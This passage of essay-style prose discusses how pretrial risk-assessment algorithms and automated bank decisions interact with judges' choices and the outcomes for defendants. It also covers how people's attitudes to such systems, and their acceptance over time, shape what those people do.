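The official's decision may not determine what happens to the defendant either. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a randomised trial of the same risk assessment in Utah, notes that "release" refers only to the judge's decision. A defendant whom the judge releases may remain in jail because immigration authorities want to begin deportation proceedings or the defendant needs a psychiatric evaluation. In Dane County, some defendants who had to pay cash did so and went home. Neither the judge's attitude to the algorithm nor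 the defendant's would explain these outcomes.

Attitudes can still affect what people do after a decision. Someone who thinks an algorithm treated them unfairly may appeal, complain to a politician or apply to another bank, while someone who thinks computers are objective may give up. But people can do these things only if they know about the algorithm, have a right of appeal and can find a bank that uses a different system. A law that required banks to tell applicants about automated decisions could therefore make attitudes matter more.

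Living with automated decisions may also change what people think of them. Airoldi quotes the sociologist Ori Schwarz, who argues that people constantly subject to algorithmic decisions come to see them as "the natural order of things". If Schwarz is right, some of the acceptance that surveys record results from systems that institutions have already introduced.
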